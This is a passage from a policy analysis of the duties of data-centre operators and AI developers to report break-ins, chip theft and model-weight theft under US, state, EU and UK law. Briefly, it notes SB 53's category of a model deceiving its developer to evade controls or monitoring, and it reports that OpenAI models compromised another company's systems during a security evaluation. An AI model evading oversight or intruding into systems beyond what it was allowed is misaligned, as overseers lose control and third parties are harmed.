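Contracts matter so much because no general federal rule requires a private operator to report a break-in. A burglary victim does not have to call the police. Federal law punishes people who actively conceal a felony, but not those who merely keep quiet about one. Under the reporting rules that do exist, a break-in is reportable only if it also involves something else, such as harm to a computer system, a loss that matters to shareholders or a threat to government secrets.

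Under workplace safety law, an employer must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours if an employee dies in a work-related incident, and within 24 hours if one is admitted to hospital. If an intruder puts a guard in hospital, the guard's employer must therefore report it. If the intruder instead steals a drive full of model weights without hurting anyone, the operator does not have to tell OSHA, and quite possibly does not have to tell any other federal agency.

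### A cyber law that is not yet in force

The broadest upcoming duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Covered companies will have to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

The duty to report depends on a final rule from CISA, which was legally due in October 2025. CISA proposed a version in April 2024 and sent the final text to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), and CISA does not seem to have published it by early December. White House review can take up to 90 days, which would end on about 30 December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies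 have to report incidents to CISA. Anyone else can report voluntarily on a web form that CISA updated in November. The new form has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, but these would not help an operator report a hole in a perimeter fence.

A physical act will count under CIRCIA only if it affects an information system. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an incident as something that jeopardises, without lawful authority, such a system or the information on it. CIRCIA's narrower definition excludes events that imminently threaten this harm but do not cause it. Neither definition requires the attacker to act through a computer. In explaining its proposed rule, CISA (2024) borrowed two definitions from NIST. One defines unauthorised access to include physical as well as logical access, and the other gives damage to equipment or a building as an example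 of a disruption.

Under the proposal, a company would have to report an incident that had any of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud or data-hosting company

An intruder who copies weights from a running server has probably caused the first. A saboteur who damages the cooling controls and stops a service for a day has probably caused the third. Someone who walks through the hall and touches nothing has caused none of them, and neither has a thief who takes uninstalled chips from the loading bay. CISA would also exclude missing credentials that the owner cancelled before anyone used them, and a lost door badge is the obvious physical equivalent. Most of CISA's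 examples are digital, though, so applying them to physical incidents involves some guesswork.

The hardest case is a stranger who spends ten minutes alone with a server and leaves no visible trace. The operator would have to report only if it reasonably believed that one of the four effects had occurred, though it would not need to be certain of the cause. A suspicion that someone swapped a part may not meet that standard, even if the owner is worried enough to scrap the machine.

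Under the fourth effect, if a burglar gets into a developer's servers through a failure at the company hosting them, the access alone could be enough to require the developer to report. A developer that owns its building would have to report the same access only if it led to a substantial loss or one of the other effects. Even if its guards saw the break-in, the hosting company would not have to report harm that fell only on its customers, unless the combined effect seriously disrupted its own business.

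The rule would also have to cover both companies. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the proposal applies to any company in one of 16 critical-infrastructure sectors if it is too big to count as a small business or meets a test specific to its sector. Most large operators would probably qualify by size. At public meetings in June 2026, many participants asked CISA to drop the size test, and the agency did not commit either way. Dropping it could matter a lot for AI sites, because the proposed tests for the information technology sector are based on criteria such as supplying the federal government or selling critical software. A site that only trains models for a private developer might meet none of them.

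### What shareholders have to hear

Publicly traded companies must report certain important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K. Since 2023 these have included material cybersecurity incidents, which go under Item 1.05. The company has four business days to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect. This deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, not from the incident itself, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Cybersecurity, Privacy, and National Security Considerations for Data Centers in 2025* (2025). The SEC does not let companies delay that decision unreasonably, but an investigation can still take weeks.

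The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unauthorised events "on" a company's information systems as well as those conducted through them. Stealing a drive from a server could therefore count as a cybersecurity incident even if the thief never accesses the network, though stealing a pallet of spare chips probably would not.

Materiality is the bigger obstacle. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in making an investment decision. The $7.5 million lost in the California burglaries of 2025 would have been a serious loss for a small operator, but AWS earns that much operating income in a little over an hour, at the rate it reported for early 2026. Competitive harm and damage to reputation also count, so the copying of a model could be material even if no equipment was missing. But the company that suffered the theft judges materiality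 first, and it may not yet know whether anyone copied anything.

Item 1.05 does not cover purely physical incidents, and no equivalent item does. A company that concludes it must take a material write-down on a destroyed building may have to file under a different item, although it can often wait and disclose the write-down in its next quarterly report. It can also disclose the incident voluntarily under Item 8.01. US law does not require companies to publish every material fact as soon as they learn it, but an omission can breach the SEC's main anti-fraud rule if it makes something else the company has said misleading. An operator that advertises a perfect security record therefore risks breaching the rule if it stays silent about an incident.

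None of this applies to a privately held operator with no registered securities. The cyber item may not be permanent, because the House Committee on Financial Services asked the SEC in 2025 to consider withdrawing it. In September 2026, Fein and colleagues still listed the SEC's disclosure rules among the duties companies should plan for.

### Companies that work for the government

The rule that comes closest to covering a break-in itself is 32 CFR 117.8, which applies to companies cleared for classified work. A cleared contractor must promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of any actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activity at any of its locations. It can telephone first, but it must follow up in writing and send a copy to the agency that oversees its clearance. It must separately report any loss or suspected compromise of classified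 information to that agency.

This rule is broader than the cyber rules in two ways. It covers even "possible" incidents, so a contractor does not have to establish that anyone reached a computer. It also applies outside the rooms where the company keeps secrets, so a cleared cloud company would seem to have to tell the FBI about suspected sabotage at an ordinary commercial hall. However, a large group may hold its clearance through a subsidiary, and the duty may then stop at that subsidiary's sites. The rule also does not list ordinary theft, which can be hard to distinguish at the time from the acts it does list. A contractor that takes an intruder for a burglar after resaleable chips may therefore decide that it has nothing to report.

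Suppliers of cloud services to federal agencies face a shorter deadline. The FedRAMP programme has long required them to report an incident to CISA, the affected agencies and FedRAMP within one hour of identifying it. The duty covers suspected incidents that could compromise federal data or the system holding it. A stranger at an open rack inside an approved system would probably qualify. The duty applies only to the approved system, so a supplier might have to report an intruder in one hall but not, under FedRAMP, in the hall next door. FedRAMP has been rewriting its rules since 2025, so the one-hour limit may change.

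Defence contractors have 72 hours to report cyber incidents affecting systems that hold sensitive defence information. The standard contract clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks, which appears to exclude the physical theft of a server. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that other federal contractors will also have to report cyber breaches within 72 hours if they hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. Whether they must report a burglary will depend on how the final text defines a breach.

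Reporting duties are less certain for AI data centres on Department of Energy land. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centres. The contractors that run the department's own facilities must report security incidents because their contracts incorporate its security orders. A company that only leases land is not such a contractor, so any duty to report would have to come from its lease or another agreement with the department, and the terms could differ from site to site. Federal trespass rules may make it a crime to enter the surrounding land without permission, but they do not require the tenant to report it.

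### Stolen chips and export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, does not seem to have any general rule requiring sites in the United States to report missing chips, even though thieves can smuggle stolen chips abroad. Export rules apply mainly to people who export, re-export or transfer goods, and the victim of a burglary has done none of these. BIS encourages companies to disclose their own violations, but this does not cover thefts, because being robbed is not a violation.

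According to BIS (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exclusion for certain recipients that have US headquarters. Exporters that use the exclusion must report to the government on where chips were sent, but these reports do not cover later thefts.

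A duty to report missing chips is more likely to appear in the conditions of an individual licence or authorisation. Since October 2024, BIS has let approved data centres in some foreign countries receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they must meet strict requirements, including physical security standards, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A further rule, issued in January 2025, set baseline security obligations for approved sites from 15 January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). BIS later declined to enforce parts of that rule, and its May 2026 guidance still referred to this non-enforcement policy (BIS, 2026), so it is unclear how much the obligations now matter. An operator in Virginia that buys its chips from a US dealer needs no export authorisation, so it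 has no such conditions to meet.

Two bills in Congress would cover part of the problem. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. As introduced, it would also require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. This is the closest any of these measures comes to a duty to report stolen chips, but it would apply to the exporter rather than to a burgled site in California. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented computing power. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells data-centre services. Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026.

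### State law and contracts

Every state has a law requiring companies to notify people when someone obtains their personal data without permission. A burglary can trigger these laws if the stolen drives held customer records. Morgan Lewis notes that some states require notice only where there is a risk of harm, while others require it for any unauthorised access. Model weights and chips are not personal data, so their theft alone would not normally require notice under these laws. Some states also have newer laws on AI developers, which may cover the theft of weights.

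Many operators therefore call a customer first. Each contract defines what counts as a security incident, so an operator with 30 tenants may have 30 definitions to follow. One contract may require the operator to report an open cage door within hours, while another may not require a report at all. Morgan Lewis suggests that operators consider telling customers even when the contract does not require it, to preserve trust. This is sensible advice, but a worried operator can easily decide to preserve trust by keeping the incident from the customer.

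### Would a sector of their own change this?

National Security Memorandum 22, issued in April 2024, divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead agency. Data centres do not have their own sector. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) confirmed this in June, and Fein and colleagues still counted 16 sectors in September. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025, but the review does not seem to have added a sector.

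The American Security Project argues that, as a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres or leading the response to attacks on them. It adds that the authorities and the public rarely learn of intrusions because nobody has to report them. This is plausible, but the think tank gives no count of unreported intrusions, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce one.

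The opposing view is that existing sectors already cover data centres. Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA leads it. Data-centre companies belong to that sector's information-sharing group, whose members are in regular contact with the FBI's field office in Northern Virginia, according to Bloomberg Government. Sites that serve banks or weapons makers may also fall under the finance or defence sectors. American Security Project accepts that data centres fall under several sectors, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that no agency is responsible. It would be more accurate to say that several agencies share responsibility. Adding a sector could just give operators another agency to contact.

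Designating an industry as a critical infrastructure sector assigns it a lead agency but does not by itself oblige anyone to report incidents. Stadiums and shopping centres have belonged to a designated sector for years, and their owners have no general federal duty to report a break-in. Adding data centres to the sectors listed in Memorandum 22 might not extend CIRCIA to any more sites, because the U.S. Code ties that law to the sectors in Presidential Policy Directive 21, the 2013 document that the memorandum replaced.

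A better argument for designation is that it would make one agency responsible for looking for patterns across sites. This would help only if the agency had the staff to do it and operators sent it reports. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government found no sign that the Trump administration wanted new security requirements for data centres.

### The duties and the gaps between them

| Source of the duty | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Status in early December 2026 | What it misses |
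|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Serious harm to an information system, or access through a compromised supplier | CISA, 72 hours | Not in force; final rule awaiting publication | Intruders who reach no system; failed attempts |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cyber incident that the company judges material | Investors and the public, four business days after that judgement | In force | Privately held operators; losses too small to matter to shareholders |
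| 32 CFR 117.8 | Possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism | FBI and the overseeing agency, promptly | In force | Companies without a clearance; ordinary theft |
| FedRAMP | Suspected compromise of a federal cloud system | CISA, affected agencies and FedRAMP, one hour | In force, but under revision | Halls outside the approved system |
| Defence contract clause | Harm done through computer networks | Defense Department, 72 hours | In force | Stolen hardware |
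| Agreements for Energy Department land | Set by each agreement | Set by each agreement | Varies by site | Anything the agreement leaves out |
| Export controls | Use of certain licences or exclusions | BIS, as the rule or licence specifies | In force | Chips stolen from an ordinary US site |
| Workplace safety law | An employee's death or admission to hospital | OSHA, eight or 24 hours | In force | Any incident without a serious injury |
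| State breach laws | Unauthorised access to personal data | The people affected and often a state official; deadlines vary | In force | Chips, model weights and sabotage |
| Customer contracts | Set by each contract | The customer; deadlines vary | Varies | Incidents outside the contract's definition; all authorities |

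## When must an AI developer report a break-in or a theft of model weights?

If a burglar copies an AI model's weights in California, the developer does not have to tell the state unless someone dies or gets hurt as a result. New York will apply the same test from January 2027. The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to report the theft itself, but its clearest requirement is in a voluntary code.

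### California's injury condition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from the developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four things count:

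- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the first mentions weights. The more natural reading is that nothing done to the weights has to be reported unless it injures someone. A lawyer could argue that the injury condition applies only to copying them, but then, if no one were hurt, a developer would have to report a stranger who looked at the weights but not one who stole them.

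This makes the duty very weak for thefts. If a spy copies a model in January and someone uses the copy to injure people in June, the developer's 15 days start in June at the earliest. Even then, the developer has to connect the injury to a stolen copy running on machines it cannot see.

The other clauses don't fill the gap. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done something specific, such as helping to make a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The weights of a leading model might be worth more than $1 billion, and the law counts intangible property, but if a person steals them on a drive, the model hasn't done any of these things.

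A developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline covers a theft only if the theft is a critical safety incident, which under the weights clause means that someone must already have been hurt. If an intruder attacks a guard and then copies the weights, the guard's injury might not count, because the developer could reasonably argue that it was caused by the break-in rather than the copying.

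The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so. The report must give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may correct the report later but does not have to, and the law does not require the report to name the site.

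SB 53 has a second, broader definition in its chapter on whistleblowers, which also covers thefts of weights that cause damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, namely those whose job includes dealing with the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the duty to report. A security engineer at the developer could tell the attorney general about an unreported theft if they reasonably believed it exposed the public to a catastrophic danger. A guard who works for the building's operator would probably not be protected.

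### New York had a broader definition

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the original text defined a safety incident as an event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The listed causes included the compromise or release of model weights, so a developer might have had to report a theft before anyone was hurt.

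That definition never took effect. Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the definition with California's, including the injury condition. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* lists the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These fell to $1 million and $3 million. Most of the amendments brought the act into line with SB 53, according to Cooley. Using the same definition in both states saves developers work, but it also copied the gap in California's law into New York's. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier-AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

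New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't wait for certainty, but it must have reason to believe that both the theft and the injury occurred. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Large developers must also register their owners, their New York offices and three contact people with the state, but not the compute sites where they keep their weights.

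### No federal override so far

No federal law or order seems to have displaced these state laws by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws a week before Governor Hochul signed New York's AI safety bill, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and IAPP says this one relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

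Congress could override state AI laws, and members of both chambers have drafted bills to do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft in June, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

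SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict and is intended to address catastrophic risk. CIRCIA, the 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, probably fails the second condition because it covers serious cyber incidents of every kind. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, a developer may have to report copied weights to CISA within 72 hours without having to report them to California.

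### The European Union's act and code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine these providers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

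The act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Indirect harm counts, which makes the definition broader than California's. It is still doubtful that the definition covers a theft that has not yet harmed anyone.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, is clearer. It sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code's examples include the exfiltration of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.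 The wording fits a burglary poorly, because it refers to breaches that the model's "involvement" led to, and a stolen model is more the target of a breach than a cause of it. But it would be odd for the Code to list exfiltration as an example and exclude ordinary theft.

The Code also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It binds only its signatories. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance with the act another way.

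These duties depend on the model rather than the location of the data centre. If a developer sells a model in the EU and a burglar copies its weights in Virginia, the developer may have to report the theft to the EU but not to any US state. The EU has separate rules for companies that run data centres.

### Three incidents under each definition

| Incident | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU AI Act alone | EU Code of Practice |
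|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies weights; no harm yet | No report | No report | Unclear | Report within five days |
| Someone tampers with a server; inspectors find it clean | No report | No report | No report | Only if the developer reasonably suspected a serious breach |
| Thieves take chips that hold no weights | No report | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report |

Inspecting a server properly for tampering may take longer than five days. If it does, a signatory that reasonably suspects someone has copied its weights would have to report before it knows the result, then correct the report if the server turns out to be clean. A developer under the state laws can finish the inspection first and doesn't have to report any finding if nobody has been hurt.

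It is understandable that laws about what models do leave out stolen chips. It is harder to defend requiring developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to injury. Thefts of frontier weights should be rare, so reporting all of them should not swamp a small office, as reports of a more common event might. The authorities can also do more about a stolen model before somebody uses it to hurt people.

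### When the developer rents the hall

All these duties fall on the developer, even when another company runs the building where the incident happens. That company then holds much of the evidence, including the door logs and video, but these laws do not require it to report anything.

When each deadline starts depends on what the developer knows. California's runs from discovery, New York's from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the Code's from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If the operator doesn't tell the developer about a break-in, these deadlines may never start.

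Even an honest operator can take a long time to tell the developer about a theft. Suppose an intruder copies weights from a rented hall on 1 March. The operator takes a week to review the logs and confirm the intrusion, and its contract allows another 72 hours to tell the tenant. The developer finds out on 11 March and has five days to report under the Code, until 16 March. The AI Office could therefore get its first report 15 days after the theft, even if everyone met their deadlines. If the theft also injured someone, California might not get a report until 26 March.

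Whether the duty works therefore depends largely on the contract. A clause requiring the operator to pass on any "critical safety incident" would be nearly useless, since the operator may not know whose model is in the cage, let alone whether a stolen copy has hurt anyone. A better clause would list things a guard can observe, such as an open cage, a broken seal or a badge used out of sequence, and set a deadline in hours for reporting them. The developer also needs the operator to keep the video, give the developer's investigators access, and impose the same terms on its security contractor.

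Both the data centre operator and the developer have reasons to limit what the operator reports. An operator that discloses an open server cage may give its tenant grounds for a damages claim. A developer that asks to be told of every door alarm may learn facts that oblige it to file a report, but if it asks for little, it can truthfully say it discovered nothing. New York's reasonable-belief test reduces the developer's incentive not to ask, but a developer still has to learn the facts before it can form a belief.

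### No official figures yet

California accepts reports from developers and the public through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An operator or guard could presumably use the portal voluntarily. The state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Both states also exempt individual reports from their public-records laws, so outsiders cannot tell whether California has received any.

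In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. This was the nearest thing to a test of SB 53, although it involved no physical break-in. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Matias and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers then quickly identified similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If developers could overlook incidents in their own tests, they could probably also overlook a quiet theft from another company's data centre.

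California may broaden the duty. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), concluded that the state still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, the Governor of California announced recommendations that included expanded incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not law, and the announcement did not mention stolen weights.

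### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage severe risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The frameworks are mostly vague, and phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common even for major decisions. The scores cover risk management in general, so they are only indirect evidence about breach disclosure.

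When AI developers do promise in their frameworks to notify governments, the promise tends to concern what a model can do. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. A burglary alone would not trigger either promise.

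SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, and to comply with it. A developer that promised in its framework to report every theft of weights and then kept one quiet could face a penalty of up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Developers' lawyers therefore have a good reason to leave such a promise out.

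Large developers must also send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators records of security violations and figures on insider risk in a confidential annex. The state could learn this way of an employee's attempt to copy weights before it harmed anyone, but the law gives developers wide discretion over what to include.

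## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore require?

The EU, the UK and Singapore all put a reporting duty on the company that runs the data centre, whereas the EU's AI Act puts one on the developer. Of the three sets of data-centre rules, only the EU's are in force so far, and only they list compromised physical access as a reason to report. The British rules would probably cover many break-ins too, while Singapore's new law is mostly about outages.

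### Three reports in the European Union

The NIS2 Directive of 2022 is the EU's main cybersecurity law. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many missed the date. It covers data-centre companies with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million, which probably includes almost every company that rents out large halls for AI. When such a company becomes aware of a "significant incident", it must send three reports to a national authority or computer-emergency team:

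- an early warning within 24 hours, which must say whether the company suspects a malicious or unlawful act
- a notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of how serious the incident is
- a final report within a month of that notification, covering the likely cause and the corrections

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report then and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

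A data-centre company normally reports to the country where it makes its cybersecurity decisions, which may not be where the building is. A company run from Dublin would report a burglary in Frankfurt to the Irish authorities, who would have to decide whether to tell the German authorities. The Frankfurt police might not hear about it unless the company also called them.

NIS2 covers incidents with physical causes as well as digital ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which sets out the details for data centres, cloud companies and several other digital businesses, describes this as an "all-hazards approach". Its examples include theft, sabotage, insider threats and unauthorised physical access. The regulation has been in force since 7 November 2024, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

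### Compromised access as a trigger

Under Article 8 of the regulation, an incident at a data-centre company is significant if any one of four things happens:

- a data-centre service becomes completely unavailable, for any length of time
- its availability is limited for more than an hour
- a suspected malicious act compromises data connected with the service
- "physical access to a data centre operated by the provider is compromised"

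The fourth has no minimum loss or duration, and it doesn't require the intruder to have reached a computer. On a plain reading, an operator that finds a stranger in its server hall has to report it, even if nothing is missing and every machine is still running.

This plain reading is probably right, though a cautious operator would want its national authority to confirm it. Article 8 only separates significant incidents from minor ones, and NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. A lawyer could argue that someone who walked through a hall and touched nothing compromised neither. But if the fourth trigger applied only when data or services had already been compromised, it would add little to the other three beyond some outages of under an hour and some accidental losses of data. The Commission seems unlikely to have written a clause about physical access for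 those cases.

The clause mainly affects timing. According to the European Commission, the deadlines start when the company, after a prompt initial assessment, has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. Becoming reasonably certain that someone copied model weights can take weeks, but an hour reviewing door logs and video may be enough to establish that someone was in the hall without permission. An operator in the EU could therefore have to submit its first report within a day of finding the intruder. Under the proposed US rule for CIRCIA, the operator would first need to believe that the intruder had harmed a system.

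The regulation does not define "compromised", so it is unclear whether several ordinary cases count. A visitor who tailgates into the computer room has probably compromised access to the data centre, but one who only gets into the lobby probably has not. A technician with a valid badge who copies weights during a repair is a harder case. The door worked as intended, so the operator might have to rely on the third trigger and show that a malicious act compromised data. It may not be able to show this until the tenant has checked its logs.

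NIS2 mostly does not require companies to report failed attacks. It defines a "near miss" as an event that could have caused an incident but did not, and companies may report near misses voluntarily. If the arsonist in Vilnius in October 2026 never got inside and the data centre kept running, the attempt was probably a near miss.

### Losses, trade secrets and injuries

Some further triggers apply to every type of company under the regulation. One is a direct financial loss of more than €500,000, or 5% of annual turnover if that is lower. Three stolen AI servers would exceed €500,000 at about $280,000 each, the price in the American smuggling case. A company counts only its own losses, so an operator would exclude the value of servers that belonged to a tenant. Its losses can include overtime, legal advice and compensation to customers, but not fines or the price of better locks. Two or more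 smaller incidents within six months also count as one significant incident if they have the same apparent root cause and together pass the financial threshold. Repeated thefts through the same broken loading door could qualify.

A company must also report an incident that has caused, or could cause, a death, considerable damage to someone's health or the exfiltration of its own trade secrets. Model weights are probably trade secrets if the developer has kept them confidential. But in a rented hall the weights are the tenant's secrets, so the operator's duty to report their exfiltration would depend on the triggers for compromised data or physical access.

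The Commission's draft of June 2024 set the financial threshold at €100,000, a fifth of the final figure. ECSO (2024), a European cybersecurity association, was among those that submitted their members' comments on the draft. The Commission also made its list of triggers exhaustive, so that companies could work out for themselves whether an incident was significant.

### Cloud halls and private training sites

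The trigger for physical access applies only to "data centre service providers". Cloud companies have a separate list, which covers a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, a partial one that affects enough users for more than an hour, and compromised data, but not physical access. A company can fall into both categories, but one that uses its buildings only to supply its own cloud service could argue that the cloud list alone applies to it. It would then have to report a break-in if the intruder copied a customer's model weights, but perhaps not if there was no trace of compromised data.

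NIS2 also leaves out data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own building and rents no space to others is therefore not a data-centre service provider. It may still fall under NIS2 in another role, for example if its model service counts as cloud computing, but that role would not bring the duty to report compromised physical access. This is awkward because a private training site may hold the model weights that a spy would most want to copy.

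The EU adopted the Critical Entities Resilience Directive alongside NIS2, but Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure, including data centres, from its reporting duty because lawmakers considered NIS2 sufficient. The directive looks better suited to physical attacks than NIS2. It covers sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters, and requires critical organisations to report serious disruptions within 24 hours. Despite the exemption, a member state can name a data centre as a critical entity, and had until July 2026 to draw up its list. A site on the list automatically gets the stricter tier of supervision under NIS2, and the authority that receives its incident reports must share them with the authority responsible for physical resilience. Member states may also set stricter national rules.

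In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal through which companies could meet several EU reporting duties at once, including those under both directives. In January 2026 it proposed amendments to NIS2 that would simplify the rules on jurisdiction and improve the data collected on ransomware. Neither proposal was aimed at break-ins, and both needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states before they could take effect.

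### The British Bill

Data centres in the UK have no comparable duty yet. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would bring them under 2018 regulations that already cover services such as energy, transport and health. As introduced, it covered data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. A large private AI training site would easily exceed the 10-megawatt threshold, though the EU's trigger for physical access would not apply to it.

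The UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025), a factsheet published with the Bill, states that data centre operators would have to report any incident that had, or "could have had", a significant impact on their systems, on the continuity of their service, or in any other way within the UK. For other essential services, the impact has to be actual or likely. The government does not explain why data centres get the wider test, but that test suits break-ins well, because operators often cannot prove or rule out the worst consequences.

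To be reportable, a break-in that touches no network must first count as an "incident", which the Bill, as introduced, defined as an event that has, or is capable of having, an adverse effect on the operation or security of network and information systems. A stranger alone beside a rack for ten minutes could have pulled out a drive or plugged in a device, so the event is capable of such an effect even if the stranger did nothing. Whether the impact could have been significant would depend partly on what the servers held. If they held a developer's newest model, an operator would find it hard to deny that it could have been.

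Other break-ins would probably fall outside the duty. If guards stop someone at the outer fence, the systems are not affected. Stealing boxed chips from the loading bay causes an expensive loss, but the chips are not yet part of a system. The last of the three tests, which covers any other significant impact, does not bring these events within the duty, because the event must still be an incident.

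The operator would send a first notification, with only its name, the service and brief details, within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. A fuller report, due within 72 hours, would give the time, nature and likely impact of the incident, so far as the operator knows them. Both would go to Ofcom, the communications regulator, and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The factsheet does not mention a final report like the EU's. If inspectors took three weeks to find a swapped part, the operator might already have filed its last required report, describing an intruder who did no apparent harm.

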